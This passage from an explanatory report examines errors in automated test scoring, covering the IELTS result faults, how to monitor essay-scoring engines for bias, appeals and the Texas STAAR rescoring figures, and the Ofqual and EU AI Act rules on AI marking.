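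With the help of immigration authorities, Cambridge English found four cases in which a wrong result had affected someone's eligibility for a visa. All four later retook the test and met the requirement. Ofqual saw no evidence of serious harm from decisions by other organisations, but warned that nobody could fully verify how far those organisations had relied on the wrong results.

The number of people harmed is probably higher than these figures. More than 20,000 people received an overall band that was too low. Someone who missed a university place in 2023 may have made other plans long before the email arrived, and would have found it hard to prove two years later that half a band was the reason.

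### Why a biased essay scorer could be harder to detect

Once Cambridge English had found the faults, it could mark the answers again by computer and establish which results were wrong. Scoring errors in essays are harder to identify because essays have no answer key. If an engine gives 6.5 to an essay that deserves 7.0, the score doesn't look like a mistake, because two examiners could easily differ by as much. The engine's bias shows only when its average score over many essays is compared with the average from human markers. Even those averages may look normal if the bias affects one group of writers, or if the engine lowers strong essays and raises weak ones.

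Correcting the results would also be harder. If an engine had scored essays a quarter of a band too low on average, adding a quarter of a band to every score would correct the average but still leave many candidates with the wrong score. Examiners could instead rescore the essays. At ten minutes each, 100,000 essays would take nearly 17,000 hours, and the new scores would still contain examiners' errors.

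### Which monitoring would reveal it

The easiest check is to compare candidates' average Writing score with their average Listening and Reading scores from week to week. With 10,000 candidates, chance moves an average by only about 0.02 of a band, so a sudden drop in Writing alone would stand out. But this check can't detect a bias that has been present since the engine was first used.

To find scoring errors once a system is in use, a provider needs human examiners to re-mark a random sample of essays. They should not see the engine's score, because an examiner who sees a 6.5 on the screen may give a score closer to it.

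As calculated earlier, 200 essays are enough to measure the average bias to within about 0.1 of a band. But if only 20 of them are by Korean speakers, the margin for that group is about a third of a band. The provider should therefore re-mark extra essays from small groups and from the top bands, and track those results separately. It should also expect false alarms. If it checks 20 groups with 95% margins, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be scored unfairly, even if the engine scores them all fairly. A second sample from that group would show whether the difference is real.

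The provider should also keep a fixed set of reference essays and rescore them after every update, since a new model can shift scores sharply. Because the essays stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the engine, and examiners don't have to mark them again. If the changes in individual scores after an update have a standard deviation of 0.4 of a band, 200 essays would show the average change to within 0.06 of a band, while 12 would show it only to within 0.25. The essays must stay out of the engine's training data, or its scores for them will be a poor guide to how it scores new essays.

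A serious limitation of reference essays is that they stay the same when candidates begin to write differently. If coaching schools start teaching phrases that the engine overvalues, the reference scores won't change, and the rise in candidates' average score will look like an improvement in their English. Having human markers re-mark recent essays would reveal the problem.

| Problem | Average scores over time | Blind re-marking, overall average | Blind re-marking by band and group | Reference essays |
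|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update lowers every score | Yes, if the drop is sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes, before release |
| Strong essays score too low and weak ones too high | No | No, the errors cancel out | Yes | Yes, if the set covers all bands |
| One language group scores too low | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Only with enough essays from that group |
| Candidates learn phrases the engine overvalues | No, it looks like progress | Yes | Yes | No |

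Monitoring systems need testing too, as Cambridge English found. A provider could deliberately lower a batch of test scores by a quarter of a band and check whether its staff receive a warning. It should also decide in advance how large a shift in scores would make it stop releasing results.

Practice websites could afford at least some of this. At the prices quoted earlier, scoring 200 reference essays with a large language model (LLM) costs less than two dollars. Paying examiners to mark the essays is the main expense, but a website can reuse their marks after every update.

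### What an appeal can correct

A candidate who thinks an IELTS result is wrong can pay for an Enquiry on Results, in which IELTS marks the test again. For Writing, another examiner reads the essays. ETS has also offered TOEFL candidates paid reviews of their Speaking and Writing scores.

The value of appealing a machine-scored test result depends on who or what marks the response again. Running the same engine again may reveal a technical fault, such as a missing paragraph, but it will usually repeat any error in how it assessed the writing. A person who reads the response without knowing the first score can reach a different one. Before paying for a review, candidates should find out whether a person or the engine will do it.

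In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), Jo Handford and Joanna Williamson argue that students can challenge a mark fairly only if they can find out how it came about, and that an AI system's explanation may be unreliable or missing. Examiners can also justify a mark afterwards with reasons that didn't produce it. But a second examiner can reread the essay against the band descriptors and judge it independently, which is more useful to the candidate than an explanation of the first mark.

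Appeals are a poor substitute for monitoring. Some IELTS candidates who received a wrong Listening or Reading result had evidently paid for an enquiry, since Cambridge English refunded such fees, but the faults still went undetected. Candidates with inflated scores have no reason to appeal, so appeals would have been very unlikely to uncover the 1,115 overall bands that were too high.

### Rescoring in Texas

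The most detailed recent figures on appeals against machine scores come from Texas, which has used an automated engine since December 2023 to score written answers on its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People did all the rescoring, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026.

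That is about one request in five, but the rate can't be applied to all scores, because schools choose which tests to send and have good reason to choose carefully. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises the Texas Tribune's reporting, a district pays $50 for each test whose score doesn't change and nothing if it does. One district sent in tests from pupils who were two points below the next performance level. In Dallas, 34% of the more than 5,100 tests sent for rescoring received a higher score.

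Fewer than 0.5% of all written answers in the Texas reading tests changed score, but this isn't the error rate, because nobody rescored most of the other answers. To find the error rate, Texas would have to rescore a random sample of answers that included those with high scores.

Computers had originally marked 58% of the answers whose scores were raised, and people had marked 42%. But computers score roughly three quarters of written answers, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, a report on the previous year's requests. If computer and human scores had been equally likely to go up, about 75% of the raised scores would have come from computers. Relative to the number of answers each marked, scores from people went up about twice as often.

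This doesn't show that the engine is more accurate than people. A spokesman for the state education agency told Menchaca that Texas uses human judgement "where it matters most", so people may score the harder answers. Schools may also be more likely to challenge some kinds of answer than others.

It is also unclear whether the scoring has become worse. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin sees the rise in requests as a sign that teachers increasingly disagree with the scores. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, thinks that more districts have learned they can ask. The numbers fit Matney's explanation better. Requests tripled while corrections only doubled, so the share of requests that led to a correction fell from roughly 31% to 21%, as one would expect if districts had begun to send in weaker cases.

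When schools decide whether to appeal, similar pupils get different treatment. Just over 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks asked for rescoring in 2026. If each request covered one test, the unsuccessful requests cost those districts and networks about $2.6 million. A pupil with a wrong score in a district that didn't ask will usually keep that score, even though a couple of points can decide whether a pupil graduates.

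Texas automatically rescores longer answers, at no charge, when a pupil is one point below the next level. This helps pupils whose schools would not have asked for a rescore. But it corrects only scores that were too low, and because the second marker also makes mistakes, it will move some pupils up to a level they should not have reached.

The agency says that having people score every essay would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Having them score a random sample to monitor the system would cost far less.

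Texas also checks the scoring of short typed answers, which a computer compares with fixed rules, much as IELTS does in Listening and Reading. Every year, experts look for answers that deserve credit but don't fit the rules, such as "ferst" for "first". The Texas Tribune reports that about 27,200 pupils received extra credit after the 2026 review, or 1.7% of the exams it covered. The essay engine had scored none of these answers. With a similar yearly review, Cambridge English might have found the problem with accents much sooner.

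### What the law requires

Under Ofqual's rules, only a person can count as an assessor, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. This is part of the reason England doesn't allow AI to be the only marker of a regulated qualification. The definition also covers anyone who reviews marks, so an exam board couldn't leave an appeal entirely to a machine either. Ofqual updated its AI policy in July 2026 but said that its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

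The IELTS marking program did not break this rule, because Ofqual doesn't count a system as AI if human experts set the answers and the system can't adapt beyond them. Cambridge English instead broke more general rules, including one requiring results to reflect what each candidate achieved. Those rules apply to any method of marking, so they would also cover a biased essay scorer. IELTS's *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026) describes Ofqual as regulating IELTS worldwide, but a test outside Ofqual's system isn't bound by its rules, even if British universities accept the results.

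The European Union's AI Act allows AI to score exams, but classes some educational uses as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and monitoring after release. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class a system as high-risk if its marks count towards a final grade or qualification, but exclude language apps that learners choose for themselves and that only give feedback.

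An IELTS practice website would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk category. This could change if a school used the same tool and teachers considered its scores when giving final grades. The European Commission gives a similar example, a learning assistant whose reports help teachers decide grades, and treats it as high-risk.

It is less certain whether the international English tests count as high-risk. The draft limits the category to systems used in or in connection with educational institutions, and a company that only sells tests may argue that it isn't an educational institution. But under the draft, a tool that learners choose for themselves also becomes high-risk if it leads to a certificate that public authorities recognise. An English test that counts towards a visa seems to fit that description, so its provider would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

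None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now apply to educational systems from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).
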